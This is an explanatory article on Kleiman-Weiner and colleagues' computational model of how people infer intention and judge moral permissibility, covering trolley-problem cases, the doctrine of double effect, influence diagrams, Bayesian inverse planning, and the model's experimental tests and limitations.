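# Kleiman-Weiner's computational model of intention and moral permissibility

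## What was the model built to explain?

Kleiman-Weiner's model of intention and moral permissibility is a computational account of how people judge what someone meant to bring about by acting and whether the act was morally permissible. Max Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, and Sydney Levine, then at Rutgers, presented it at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in Pasadena in July 2015. Kleiman-Weiner extended the work and added new studies in the seventh chapter of his 2018 MIT doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, which Tenenbaum supervised. Later researchers have corrected the model's definition of intention and applied the idea to AI systems.

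Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, introduce the problem with a general whose attack wins a military objective and kills civilians. The general may have wanted the objective and accepted the deaths as a side effect, or may have planned the deaths to demoralise the enemy. The attack and its results would look the same in both cases, but most people would want to know which it was before judging the general.

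The two generals differ in what they intended. An agent intends an outcome, as an end or as a means, if the agent's choice depended on it. A side effect is an outcome the agent foresaw but whose absence would not have changed the choice. The first general would have attacked even if the civilians had already fled, so their deaths were a side effect. The second general would have had no reason to attack in that case, so the deaths were intended. This holds even if the second general took no pleasure in them and would have preferred to break the enemy's morale some other way.

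A long tradition in moral philosophy gives this difference great weight. The doctrine of double effect is the principle that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm intended would not be. Kleiman-Weiner, following the legal scholar John Mikhail, lists four conditions under which the doctrine permits an act:

1. The action itself is not morally impermissible.
2. The agent intends the good outcomes and does not intend the bad ones.
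3. Every way of achieving the good outcomes would bring the bad ones with it.
4. The bad outcomes are not disproportionate to the good ones.

The first general may satisfy all four conditions, if the objective is important enough and no other attack would spare the civilians. The second general fails the second condition no matter how important the objective is.

Intention also matters in law. Kleiman-Weiner points out that people can be punished for intending harm that never happens, but not for merely wishing to harm an enemy. Whether intention *ought* to decide permissibility is more contested. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines someone who saves the life of a political opponent's mother only to keep the opponent from inheriting her money and spending it on the campaign. Scanlon holds that the rescue is permissible despite the ugly motive.

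Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues did not have to settle that dispute, because their model describes how people judge and makes no claim about how they should. Cushman (2014) calls it well established that the doctrine captures a consistent feature of human moral judgment, though psychologists have several rival theories of why. Most of these theories treat the pattern as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, and Cushman adds that this may give philosophers some reason to doubt its moral authority.

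### The side track and the loop track

The standard evidence comes from trolley problems, imagined cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people and someone can intervene. They are unrealistic, and psychologists had studied them heavily long before 2015. Kleiman-Weiner defends using them on the practical grounds that readers and participants already know them, their causal structure is clear, and an experimenter can easily vary who stands where.

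Two cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson matter most here. In the side track case, a trolley is heading for five people, and an agent standing by a switch can turn it onto a branch where there is one person. In the loop track case, the branch rejoins the main line, so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the one person on the loop, whose body will stop it. If the agent throws the switch, five people live and one dies in both cases.

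People nevertheless judge throwing the switch to be less permissible on the loop track than on the side track, a finding that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take from Mikhail's 2007 article *Universal Moral Grammar*. The number of lives at stake cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. The usual explanation appeals to intention. On the loop track, the agent needs the trolley to hit the one person, because otherwise it would come round and kill the five. On the side track, the agent would throw the switch even more readily if that person were not there.

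In the loop case, the agent does not strictly need the person on the track to die, because the trolley would stop and the five would live even if that person survived being hit. So the doctrine of double effect counts against the agent only if being struck by a trolley is bad apart from the death that follows.

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a web study that Mikhail co-wrote, measured a closely related contrast. About 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website responded between September 2003 and January 2004. The study first compared two familiar cases. Denise, a passenger on an out-of-control train, can turn it away from five people and towards one, and 89% of respondents said that she may. Frank, on a footbridge, can shove a heavy man into the train's path to save the five, and only 11% said that he may. This gap doesn't isolate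 the effect of intention, because Frank also lays hands on his victim and creates a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one.

Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a second pair of cases that differ in only one respect. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that can save five people but harms one. Hitting the one person is Ned's means of saving the five, as in the loop track, whereas in Oscar's case it is a foreseen side effect. Among 2,612 people whose first case was one of these two, 56% found Ned's action permissible and 72% found Oscar's permissible.

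That 16-point gap is modest, and it is the cleanest measure here of the effect of the distinction between means and side effect alone. More than half of the respondents allowed Ned to use a person as a brake. The deaths in Oscar's and Denise's cases are both side effects, yet those cases differ by 17 points, so other details of a story can affect people's judgments about as much as intention does. A model of permissibility therefore has to account for other factors as well as intention.

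In the same study, Hauser and colleagues also asked people to justify their answers, and most could not give a justification that accounted for their own judgments. If people apply something like double effect without being able to state it, researchers can't learn the rule by asking for it. They have to reconstruct it from the pattern of people's judgments, which is one reason to build a computational model.

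Later studies have found the same ordering of the two trolley cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) surveyed 70,000 people and found more support for throwing the switch on the side track than on the loop track in all 42 countries. The country averages were 81% and 72%. Small samples can easily miss a difference of that size. In Many Labs 2, an earlier replication project covering 19 countries, the difference was statistically significant in 11 countries, in the same direction in another six, and weakly reversed in the two with the smallest samples. Awad and colleagues asked what the man at the switch *should* do, which differs slightly from what he *may* do, and their participants were volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated men. These limitations give little reason to doubt the ordering, but they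 make the exact percentages less reliable.

These figures do not directly show that intention causes the difference, because respondents judged only the act. Other work gives some support for the link. Kleiman-Weiner cites a 2008 study by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues in which people judged that the agent in the loop track case acted more intentionally and was more responsible than the agent in the side track case. Cushman and Young (2011) argue more generally that the difference between means and side effect affects moral judgment through the intentions people attribute, and that the processes for attributing them are not specific to morality. If that is right, a theory of these moral judgments first needs a theory of how people attribute intentions. The 2015 model follows this order, inferring the agent's intention and then using it to judge permissibility.

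### Why an intention is more than a desire

Kleiman-Weiner and his coauthors hold that working out what someone intended takes more than working out what they wanted, for reasons that come largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In an example of Bratman's that Kleiman-Weiner retells, a person wants a milkshake and also wants to go on a diet. These desires can conflict indefinitely without the person being irrational, and if the desire to diet is strong enough, the person doesn't buy the milkshake. But the same person cannot coherently *intend* both to keep to the diet and to drink the milkshake, because intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with each other.

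In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) explains why intentions, unlike ordinary desires, need to be consistent with each other and with a person's beliefs. People are planning creatures who often decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options that attract them equally. They can then arrange the rest of their time around the decision, and other people can rely on it. Intentions are typically parts of such plans, and a plan can coordinate a person's activities only if all of it could be carried out in the world as the person believes it to be. Desires can conflict. In Bratman's example, a person wants both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one.

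On this view, an intention is a partial plan to which the agent is committed. The plan is partial because it leaves details open. Someone who has decided to drive to a friend's house on Saturday may not yet have chosen a route or a departure time. Because they are committed to going, they look for a route and turn down a lunch invitation that would clash with the trip. Merely wanting to see the friend would not lead them to do either.

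The psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, whom Kleiman-Weiner also draws on, distinguish desire from intention in a similar way. A desire can be about anything, including the weather or another person's behaviour, while an intention is about the intender's own action. Intentions typically result from reasoning that starts with desires, and only intentions involve a commitment to act.

Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that thing. In his example, a skilled player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that it is impossible to hit both, but there is a reward for hitting either, so trying for both is sensible. If the player hits the first target, it seems clear that the player hit it intentionally. But if that required an intention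 to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player must also have intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to hold two intentions that could not both succeed. Bratman concludes that the player intended something, but need not have intended to hit that target. The everyday word "intentionally" is therefore a poor guide to what someone's plan contained, which is what the 2015 model was built to infer.

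### What earlier models left out

By 2015, cognitive scientists already had a successful way of modelling how people infer one another's mental states. It starts from expected utility, a standard measure of how good an option is for an agent. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values the agent places on its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose an agent who values every life equally can throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people to a side track with one person on it, and the switch works nine times in ten. Throwing it saves 4.5 people and kills 0.9 on average, so a rational agent throws it.

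That calculation runs from what an agent wants and believes to what the agent does. An observer sees only the action. Inverse planning is the idea that observers run the calculation backwards, asking which wants and beliefs would make the action rational. Suppose a woman walks past one café to reach another further down the street. She may prefer the second café's coffee, or she may think the first is closed. The walk would not make sense if she liked the first café better and knew it was open. The observer starts with a sense of how likely each explanation is and revises it after seeing what she did, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence. Tenenbaum had helped develop this approach with Chris Baker and Rebecca Saxe in a 2009 paper, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*.

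Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues saw a gap in earlier inverse planning models, which inferred beliefs and desires but not intentions. In the two trolley cases, an observer using inverse planning might correctly conclude that both agents would rather nobody died, care more about five lives than about one, and know where their tracks lead. But these conclusions don't identify the collision as part of the plan in one case and a side effect in the other. The agents' beliefs about the track contain the information needed to make this distinction, but the earlier models had no step for making it.

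Moral psychologists had largely avoided the problem of how observers infer intention. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, complain that theories of moral judgment tended either to ignore it or to assume an answer without evidence, and that experimenters often just told participants what the agent intended. Yet any action has countless effects. A student who raises a hand to answer a question may also stir the air, catch the eye of someone behind and hit a neighbour who has just stood up, but onlookers know at once that the student meant to answer the question.

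Levine and colleagues propose that people presume good intent by default. When an act has one good effect and one bad one, observers assume the agent intended the good one unless something suggests otherwise. They report support for this from experiments with adults and preschool children. The proposal is compatible with inverse planning, because an observer who infers a person's goals from an action has to start with some assumption about what people usually want.

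Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already formalised intention in a logical theory published in 1990. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claimed novelty for a probabilistic model, built on inverse planning, that could separate what an agent intended from what the agent merely foresaw. They took their requirements from Bratman. An intention had to be a partial plan linking means to ends, predict what the agent's actions would lead to, and distinguish the outcomes the agent was committed to from side effects. It also had to cover future actions, because an act that looks terrible on its own may be the first step in a rescue. Finally, it had to supply reasons for acting that a judgment of permissibility could draw on. To meet these requirements, they represented the agent's decision as a graph of choices, consequences and values, and tested which of the foreseen consequences the choice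 had depended on.

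## How does the model work out what an agent intended?

If an observer already knows what an agent wants and believes, the model can find the agent's intention from a diagram of the decision alone. Observers seldom know that much, so the model can also infer what the agent wants from a single action.

### Drawing the decision

An influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the states of the world they affect, and the utilities that result. Decision nodes are rectangles, state nodes are circles, and utility nodes are diamonds. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

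In the side track case, the diagram has one decision node, for whether to throw the switch. An arrow leads from it to a state node for which track the trolley takes, and two chains branch from there. One covers whether the trolley hits the five people and whether it kills them, and ends in a utility node worth +5 if the agent saves them. The other covers whether the trolley hits and kills the man on the side track, and ends in a utility node worth −1 if he dies.

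A Bayesian network, the standard graph for probabilistic causes and effects, could show the same events, but not that the agent chooses actions for their reward. Jern and Kemp (2011) illustrate the difference in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*. Alice sees the colour of a rolled die and earns a reward for naming it. A Bayesian network can record that she always names the colour she sees. But if the rules change so that she earns the reward for naming the *other* colour, the network still predicts that she will match the die. An influence diagram predicts that she will switch, because it represents her as choosing whatever earns the reward. The test for intention relies on this kind of prediction, since it involves changing the diagram and working out what the agent would then do.

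Jern and Kemp also found some evidence that people reason about each other in this way. Fifteen undergraduates watched ten rounds of a simple game and judged how much of the board the player had been able to see. Their judgments correlated at 0.95 with a model in which players always maximise their expected score, but at only 0.61 with one in which players choose each option in proportion to its expected score. The study was small, the game was easy, and the participants judged the player's knowledge rather than intentions.

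### The best plan and what it leads to

A policy, written σ, is a setting of all the agent's decisions. An outcome, written ζ, gives a value to every node in the diagram. The utility of an outcome, U(ζ), is the sum of its utility nodes. In this notation, the expected utility of a policy is:

EU(σ) = Σ P(ζ | σ) × U(ζ), summed over all outcomes ζ

The optimal policy, σ\*, is the one with the highest expected utility:

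σ\* = the σ that maximises EU(σ)

In the side-track case, doing nothing is worth 0 and throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 = 4, both measured against what would happen without intervention. The model also subtracts a small penalty for any departure from the default of doing nothing, but the penalty is far too small to change the result here, so the optimal policy is to throw the switch.

The next step is to find the best foreseen outcome, F, which is the result the agent can optimistically expect from the optimal policy:

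F = the ζ that maximises U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ\*)

In the side-track case, the results of throwing the switch are certain, so F is what happens when it is thrown, which is that the five live and the man on the side track dies. If the switch worked only nine times in ten, F would still be the outcome in which it works. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues justify leaving backup plans out of F by pointing to efficient planning programs, which plan for the likely course of events and replan if something else happens.

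The formula for F gives an answer that depends on where zero utility is set, a flaw that doesn't show when outcomes are certain. Suppose we score the unreliable switch only by deaths, at −1 each. Success has utility −1 and probability 0.9, for a product of −0.9, while failure has utility −5 and probability 0.1, for a product of −0.5. The formula picks the larger product, so it selects the outcome in which the switch fails and five people die. Moving the zero point never changes which policy is optimal, so it should not change what the agent foresees either.

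The model also fits ordinary language less well when a plan depends on luck. Kleiman-Weiner remarks that someone who buys a lottery ticket *hopes* to win five million dollars, and that it would be strange to say they intend to.

### Which outcomes did the choice depend on?

The best foreseen outcome includes side effects as well as intended outcomes. To separate them, the 2015 paper defines an intention as a set of nodes, with their values, that meets three conditions:

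1. The nodes have the values that the agent foresees under the optimal policy.
2. If one removes these nodes from the diagram, the optimal policy changes.
3. The set is minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it would change the policy.

The second condition, the counterfactual test, is that the agent would have chosen differently if a given outcome had not been at stake. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapted it from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. On a simple counterfactual view, a spark caused a fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. Here the effect is the agent's plan, and the candidate causes are the outcomes that might have given the agent a reason to adopt it.

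The definition tests *sets* of nodes because an agent may have two reasons for acting, either of which would have been enough. For example, an agent may want to save one person on the main track and also want two people on the side track dead. The agent would throw the switch for either reason alone, so removing only one outcome doesn't change the choice, and testing the outcomes separately would count neither as intended. Removing both does change the choice, so the pair forms a minimal set and the agent intended both. According to the thesis, such cases are rare in reasoning about physical causes but extremely common in reasoning about intentions, since people usually have several possible reasons for what they do.

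### Three tracks

In the side track case, if we remove the nodes for hitting and killing the man, along with the −1 that follows, throwing the switch is worth 5 instead of 4. The agent still throws it, so the man's death is a side effect. If we restore those nodes and remove the ones for the five people, throwing the switch would only cause a death. The agent no longer throws it, so saving the five is intended.

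In the loop track case, the diagram needs one more arrow, because whether the trolley reaches the five depends on whether it hits the man on the loop. If the trolley hits him but he survives, the five still live and the agent still throws the switch, so killing him is not intended. If the trolley does not hit him, it comes round and kills the five anyway. Throwing the switch then gains nothing and carries a small penalty for acting, so the agent does nothing, which means that hitting him is intended.

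Without that small cost, throwing the switch and leaving it alone would be equally good once the collision was left out, and the definition would not require the policy to change.

The result also depends on giving the collision and the death separate nodes. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if a single node covers both, the agent intends the man's death, because the death is then what stops the trolley. They suggest that this simpler diagram suits someone who cannot imagine the man being hit without being killed. So two observers who agree about the track and what the agent wants can disagree about what the agent intended if they divide up the events differently.

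Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised the side-side track case to test whether the model could handle plans with more than one step. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track. A second switch, beyond the first, can divert the trolley to an empty track before it reaches the five. Someone who throws the first switch temporarily sends the trolley toward five people to save one.

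Throwing only the first switch is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Throwing both is worth 1, minus a small penalty for each throw, because everybody lives. The optimal policy is therefore to throw both, and an agent following it already intends to throw the second switch when only the first has moved. The agent would have no reason to throw the first switch if nobody were on the main track, and would throw only the first if nobody were on the side track. The agent therefore intends both to save the one and to spare the five, even though the five were in no danger until the agent acted.

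The thesis distinguishes intending *to* do something, such as throwing the second switch, from intending *that* the world be a certain way, such as the five being alive. A set of nodes can contain both kinds. Kleiman-Weiner adds that an agent who stored a plan in this form could follow it without deliberating again at every step and, if something went wrong, could look for a way back to the intended state. But he leaves open whether agents deliberate like this, because he built the model to describe how observers understand them.

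An agent can also get what they want without intending it. Kleiman-Weiner takes an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which Louis sets out by car to kill his uncle. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis has no reason to think the pedestrian is his uncle and would have preferred not to hit anyone on the way. The death fulfils his desire, but he does not intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian.

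### Two loose points in the definition

It isn't clear what removing a node means. Deleting the node for hitting the man leaves the node for killing him without its input, and the 2015 paper does not specify what value the second node should then take. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls the wording "a little ambiguous" and substitutes a procedure that works backwards from the last node. Each step rules out the node's foreseen value and checks whether the best policy changes.

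Kleiman-Weiner's thesis instead describes nodes as "fixed", although its third condition still allows them to be "removed or fixed". A fixed node keeps the same value whatever the agent does, so it cannot be a reason for choosing one action over another. The natural reading is that it keeps its foreseen value. In the side track case, this means imagining that the five are safe whether or not anyone throws the switch, while Ashton's procedure means imagining that they are doomed either way. In both situations the switch makes no difference to the five, so the agent leaves it alone. The two readings give the same result on all three tracks.

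The other problem is the requirement that the set be minimal. In the paper's figure for the side track, the intention is a chain of nodes: the trolley does not hit the five, it does not kill them, and the agent gains 5. But removing the +5 node alone would stop the agent from throwing the switch. Read literally, the third condition allows that single node as an intention and rules out the chain, because the chain contains a smaller set that passes the test.

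One repair is to count a node as intended if it belongs to *any* minimal set. This recovers the chain in the figure, because each link passes the test alone. It also keeps both reasons of the agent who wants to save one person and kill two. Ashton's procedure recovers the chain too, but it misses both of that agent's reasons because it tests one node at a time. Ashton also notes that an unbroken path of intended nodes seems to run from the action to the goal in the 2015 paper's examples, although the paper never lists this as a requirement.

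### Inferring the intention from one action

So far the observer has known how much the agent values each life. Without that knowledge, the observer has to rely on inverse planning. The model represents the observer's uncertainty as a range of possible agents, each with different desires (D) and norms (N). Each possible agent has their own influence diagram, and therefore their own best plan and intention (I). After seeing the action (A), the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

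P(I, D, N | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) ÷ P(A)

The first factor, P(D, N), is the prior, or how common the observer thinks each combination of desires and norms is before seeing anything. P(I | D, N) comes from planning in the diagram that those desires and norms produce. P(A | I) is the probability of the observed action given the intention.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could not calculate P(A) directly, so they used rejection sampling. The computer draws an agent at random from the prior, works out what that agent would do and intend, and keeps the agent only if its action matches the one observed. After many draws, the model estimates the probability that the real agent intended to kill as the share of kept agents who intended to.

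The prior allows for malice by assigning a probability of 0.1 to the agent wanting as many people dead as possible. Otherwise, there is an independent probability of 0.05 for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. Most agents therefore value everyone's life, which gives the model something like the presumption of good intent that Levine and colleagues propose. The researchers chose these values to fit their participants' answers, so the values don't independently measure how suspicious people are.

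The agent's valuations are also noisy. The model multiplies the value of the people on each track by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. This noise represents errors of perception and judgment, and anything else the model leaves out. If *m* people are on the main track and *s* on the side track, an agent who values all of them will throw the switch with probability *m*/(*m* + *s*), leaving aside the small cost of acting. The paper does not give the mean of the noise, but the result doesn't depend on it as long as both tracks have the same mean.

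Take 1v2, with one person on the main track and two on the side track, and suppose the agent throws the switch. There are four types of agent to consider:

| What the agent wants | Prior probability | Probability of throwing | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone to live | 0.812 | 1/3 | 0.271 |
| Only the two on the side track dead | 0.043 | 1 | 0.043 |
| Only the one on the main track dead | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
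| Everyone dead | 0.102 | 2/3 | 0.068 |

The products sum to 0.382, the overall probability that the agent throws the switch. The second and fourth types intend to kill when they throw it, and together they contribute 0.111. The probability that the agent intended to kill is therefore 0.111/0.382, or about 0.29. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for 5v1, 0.19 for 1v1 and 0.49 for 1v5. All these numbers are illustrative calculations from the fitted priors, assuming that throwing the switch does not itself lower the agent's utility. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not report them.

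On this track, the model can infer that someone meant to kill only because it allows for malice. Killing the people on the side track never helps to save anyone, so an agent who values every life cannot intend it. Even in 1v5, where the agent kills five people to save one, the model assigns about half of the probability to well-meaning agents whose noisy valuations led them to the worse choice. The result also depends on the prior. In his thesis, Kleiman-Weiner refitted the model and set both probabilities of malice at 0.05, which would lower the figure for 1v2 from 0.29 to about 0.22, again ignoring the cost of acting.

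Testing sets of nodes also changes the result here. The agent who wants only the two on the side track dead would have thrown the switch anyway to save the one. If the model tested each outcome separately, it would count this agent's killing as a side effect, and the probability of an intention to kill would fall from 0.29 to 0.18.

### When the agent's brother is on the track

The model includes norms when one of the people is the agent's brother. The agent may follow the norm that all lives count equally or the norm that loved ones count for more. The fitted prior gives the second norm a probability of 0.55, and an agent who follows it values the brother as much as 30 strangers.

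In another case, the agent's brother is on the main track and two strangers are on the side track, and the agent again throws the switch. The calculation used for 1v2, extended to cover both norms, gives a probability of only about 0.12 that the agent intended to kill. The deaths are the same as in 1v2, but the observer has a better explanation for them, which is that the agent puts loved ones first. The probability of that rises from 0.55 to about 0.72.

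If the brother and the strangers change places, throwing the switch saves the two strangers but kills the brother. The probability that an agent who throws it intended to kill is then about 0.29, compared with about 0.12 if all three people were strangers. The agent may be unusually impartial or may have wanted his brother dead, and the model raises the probability of both. The probability that he puts loved ones first falls to about 0.27.

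## How does the model judge permissibility, and do people agree with it?

The model converts the observer's probability that the agent intended to kill into a probability that people will call the act permissible. Kleiman-Weiner proposed two rules for this step. The 2015 rule adds a score for intention to a score for lives saved. Under the 2018 rule, either a bad intention or needless harm can make an act impermissible on its own.

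### The 2015 rule

Let p be the probability that the agent intended to harm someone, and let Δ be the number of people saved minus the number killed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues calculate two scores between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum:

intention score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (0.3 − p)))

lives score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × Δ))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

Both scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve. The intention curve is steep and passes one half at p = 0.3, so even a moderate suspicion of malice lowers the score sharply. The lives curve is much flatter and passes one half when the act saves as many people as it kills.

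The illustrative probabilities worked out earlier for an agent who throws the switch give these results:

| Track | Probability of intent to kill | Intention score | Lives score | Permissibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5v1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 1v1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1v2 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1v5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Norms affect permissibility through the intention score. If the one person on the main track in 1v2 is the agent's brother, the probability that the agent intended to kill falls to about 0.12, which raises permissibility from 0.50 to 0.70.

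### The 2015 experiment

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each story, a man called Hank throws a switch. Each track holds one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The researchers used all 11 combinations with a single person on at least one track.

Participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he threw it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill the people on the main track. They then used a slider to rate whether Hank more likely believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

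People found it more permissible for Hank to throw the switch when doing so saved more lives and killed fewer people. They were less willing to accept the death of Hank's brother than that of a stranger. When throwing the switch saved his brother, they found it less permissible the more strangers it killed. If Hank killed at least as many people as he saved, or killed his brother, people were most likely to say that he meant to kill.

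The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at R = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. A reduced version with three of the five fitted parameters still reached 0.95. This version dropped the 0.8 weight, so it apparently predicted permissibility from intention alone.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers fitted the parameters to the same answers that the model then explained, and the count of five parameters omits the constants that shape the two curves. The figure of 0.97 also pools all the questions. In every configuration, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill, so a model gains some of its correlation just by getting that difference right. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predictions are at the right level. The paper describes participants as finding the switch "highly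 impermissible" in 1v2, but the calculation above gives an even split.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment did not test the distinction between means and side effect. All 11 configurations use the side track layout, where killing someone never helps to save anyone else. For the loop track, the researchers only checked that the model agreed with the published finding that people judge it less permissible. They had no data on the side-side track.

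### A rule closer to double effect

A weighted sum lets a good score on one term make up for a bad score on the other. If an agent whose good intentions nobody doubts kills 100 people to save one, the lives score is practically zero, but the intention score still adds 0.71 to the total. An agent who certainly meant to kill can still gain up to 0.2 if enough other people survive as a result. The doctrine of double effect doesn't let one condition make up for another, because an act has to meet all of them.

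Kleiman-Weiner's thesis replaces the sum with a "noisy-or", a formula in which any one of several faults can be enough to make an act impermissible. It simplifies to a product:

permissibility = (1 − p) × h ÷ (1 + g)

Here h is the probability that the agent intended to help, and g is the gap between the expected outcomes of the act and the best available alternative. When only strangers are involved, g is a number of lives. If the agent puts loved ones first and society accepts that norm, g depends on how the agent values each person. The division by 1 + g applies only to actions that cause harm, so the permissibility of a failure to act depends only on the agent's intentions.

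If an observer is certain that the agent intended harm, the model gives the act a permissibility of zero, no matter how many people it saves. If a well-meaning agent kills 100 people to save one, the act's permissibility is 0.01. Kleiman-Weiner concludes that his theory is broader than double effect and includes it as a special case, because in his theory permissibility comes in degrees and observers are often unsure what someone intended.

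If we again ignore the small penalty for acting, the new rule with the thesis's parameters gives about 0.92 for 5v1, 0.35 for 1v2 and 0.10 for 1v5. It is therefore more lenient than the 2015 rule when the agent saves the larger group and harsher when the agent saves the smaller one.

### Three larger studies

The thesis tests this rule in three studies, again on Mechanical Turk. The agent throws the switch in half of the scenarios and leaves it alone in the other half.

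| Study | Participants | Scenarios | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brother | 202 | 22 | 0.97 |
| Unreliable second switch | 198 | 16 | 0.96 |
| Valuable equipment | 245 | 30 | 0.93 |

The first study used the same 11 configurations as the 2015 experiment and found the same trends. It also found that in every configuration, people judged leaving the switch alone more permissible than throwing it.

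The second study supplied the missing data on the side-side track. One person was on the main track and either two or five were on the side track. The second switch, which could send the trolley on to an empty track, was broken with probability 0, 0.4, 0.9 or 1. With five people on the side track and a probability of 0.4, throwing the first switch kills two people on average, while doing nothing leaves one to die for certain. Someone who throws it may want the five dead, or may accept the risk for a chance to save everyone. To allow for this, Kleiman-Weiner gave the possible agents different attitudes to risk. A risk-averse agent gives more weight to possible losses, and a risk-seeking one to possible gains.

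Participants found an act less permissible the more deaths it could be expected to cause. They inferred that agents who threw the switch liked risk and that those who did not were averse to it. When they thought the agent did not mean to kill the people on the side track, they also expected the agent to throw the second switch, as the model predicts for an intention that covers a whole plan. They generally excused inaction more readily than action, but they judged doing nothing extremely impermissible when the second switch was certain to work and the agent could therefore have saved everybody.

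In the third study, Hank owns a train company, and on some trials one of the tracks has equipment on it that would cost over 20 million dollars to replace. When he diverted the trolley away from one person and the equipment and towards five people, participants tended to infer that he was only protecting the equipment, and didn't want to save the one person or kill the five. The model makes the same inference, because protecting the equipment could explain his choice, which leaves less reason to infer another motive.

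Ten of the 30 equipment scenarios repeat ones from the first study, so the three studies cover 58 different dilemmas. Across all 288 average judgments, the planning model, with four fitted parameters, correlated with people's answers at R = 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner compared it with a 96-parameter cue-based model, which predicts each kind of answer from a weighted combination of surface features, such as the number of people on each track and whether the brother is there. He split the data in half 100 times, fitted both models to one half and tested them on the other. On the held-out half, the planning model's correlation was 0.94 and the cue-based model's was 0.71.

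The result is good evidence that the planning model's success does not come from having many adjustable parameters. It is weaker evidence that people reason as the model does, because the cue model was easy to beat. The cue model had to estimate 96 weights from about 144 judgments, and it could not use what it learned about one question to predict answers to another. The random split also put closely related scenarios in both halves, so neither model had to predict an unfamiliar kind of dilemma. None of the 58 dilemmas makes harming one person a means of saving another, so they do not test the loop track.

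### How strongly do people presume good intentions?

Participants in the equipment study also assumed, unless something suggested otherwise, that an agent who did the right thing did it for the right reason. The model predicts this charitable reading because it assigns malice a low prior probability.

Levine and colleagues tested the presumption directly by varying what they told people about the agent's intention. When a standard 5v1 story did not mention it, 59 of 60 adults (98%) said that the agent threw the switch to save the five. The proportion was the same when participants were told that this was his aim. When they were told that he aimed to kill the one, a third still said that he acted to save the five.

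Preschool children were less unanimous but showed a similar pattern. They heard about a girl who puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's. Of the 50 children who heard nothing about her aim, 66% said she had not made the one child sad on purpose. Only 14% said this when they were told that she meant to make that child sad.

Levine and colleagues reversed the numbers to test whether adults had inferred good intentions in 5v1 only because throwing the switch saved more people. In 1v5, 95% of adults still said that the agent acted to save the one person, yet only 30% found the act permissible, compared with 72% in 5v1.

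This is a problem for the 2015 rule. Its prediction of 0.22 for 1v5 is not far from 30%, but it assumes a probability of 0.49 that the agent meant to kill, and only 5% of these participants said he did. With their own answers about intention, the rule predicts that 72% will find the act permissible. The comparison is imperfect because Levine and colleagues made people choose between the two motives, whereas the 2015 experiment asked about each separately. Even so, most of these people seem to have condemned the act because it killed more people than it saved, without thinking the agent meant to kill.

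The 2018 rule handles this case better, because even an agent with perfect intentions scores only 0.2 for killing five to save one. It does worse on 5v1, where the agent kills one to save five. An agent who means well and minimises the number of deaths should score close to 1, yet more than a quarter of participants rejected the act. Neither a bad intention nor a needless death explains their objection, so they may think it wrong to kill the one person at all.

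### Can a permissible act have a bad motive?

Both rules imply that a bad intention can make an otherwise acceptable act impermissible. Scanlon denies that it does so in the cases usually offered as evidence for double effect. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a military commander asking a prime minister whether a bombing raid is permissible. The raid will destroy a munitions factory and kill some civilians, whose deaths may also weaken public support for the war. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on which of these effects the commander intends. The commander needs to know whether the expected benefits justify the deaths.

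Scanlon also discusses Thomson's example of a doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller that will relieve the pain but also cause death. The doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of the patient dying. This is a serious moral fault, but it doesn't mean the patient should have to wait for a kinder doctor.

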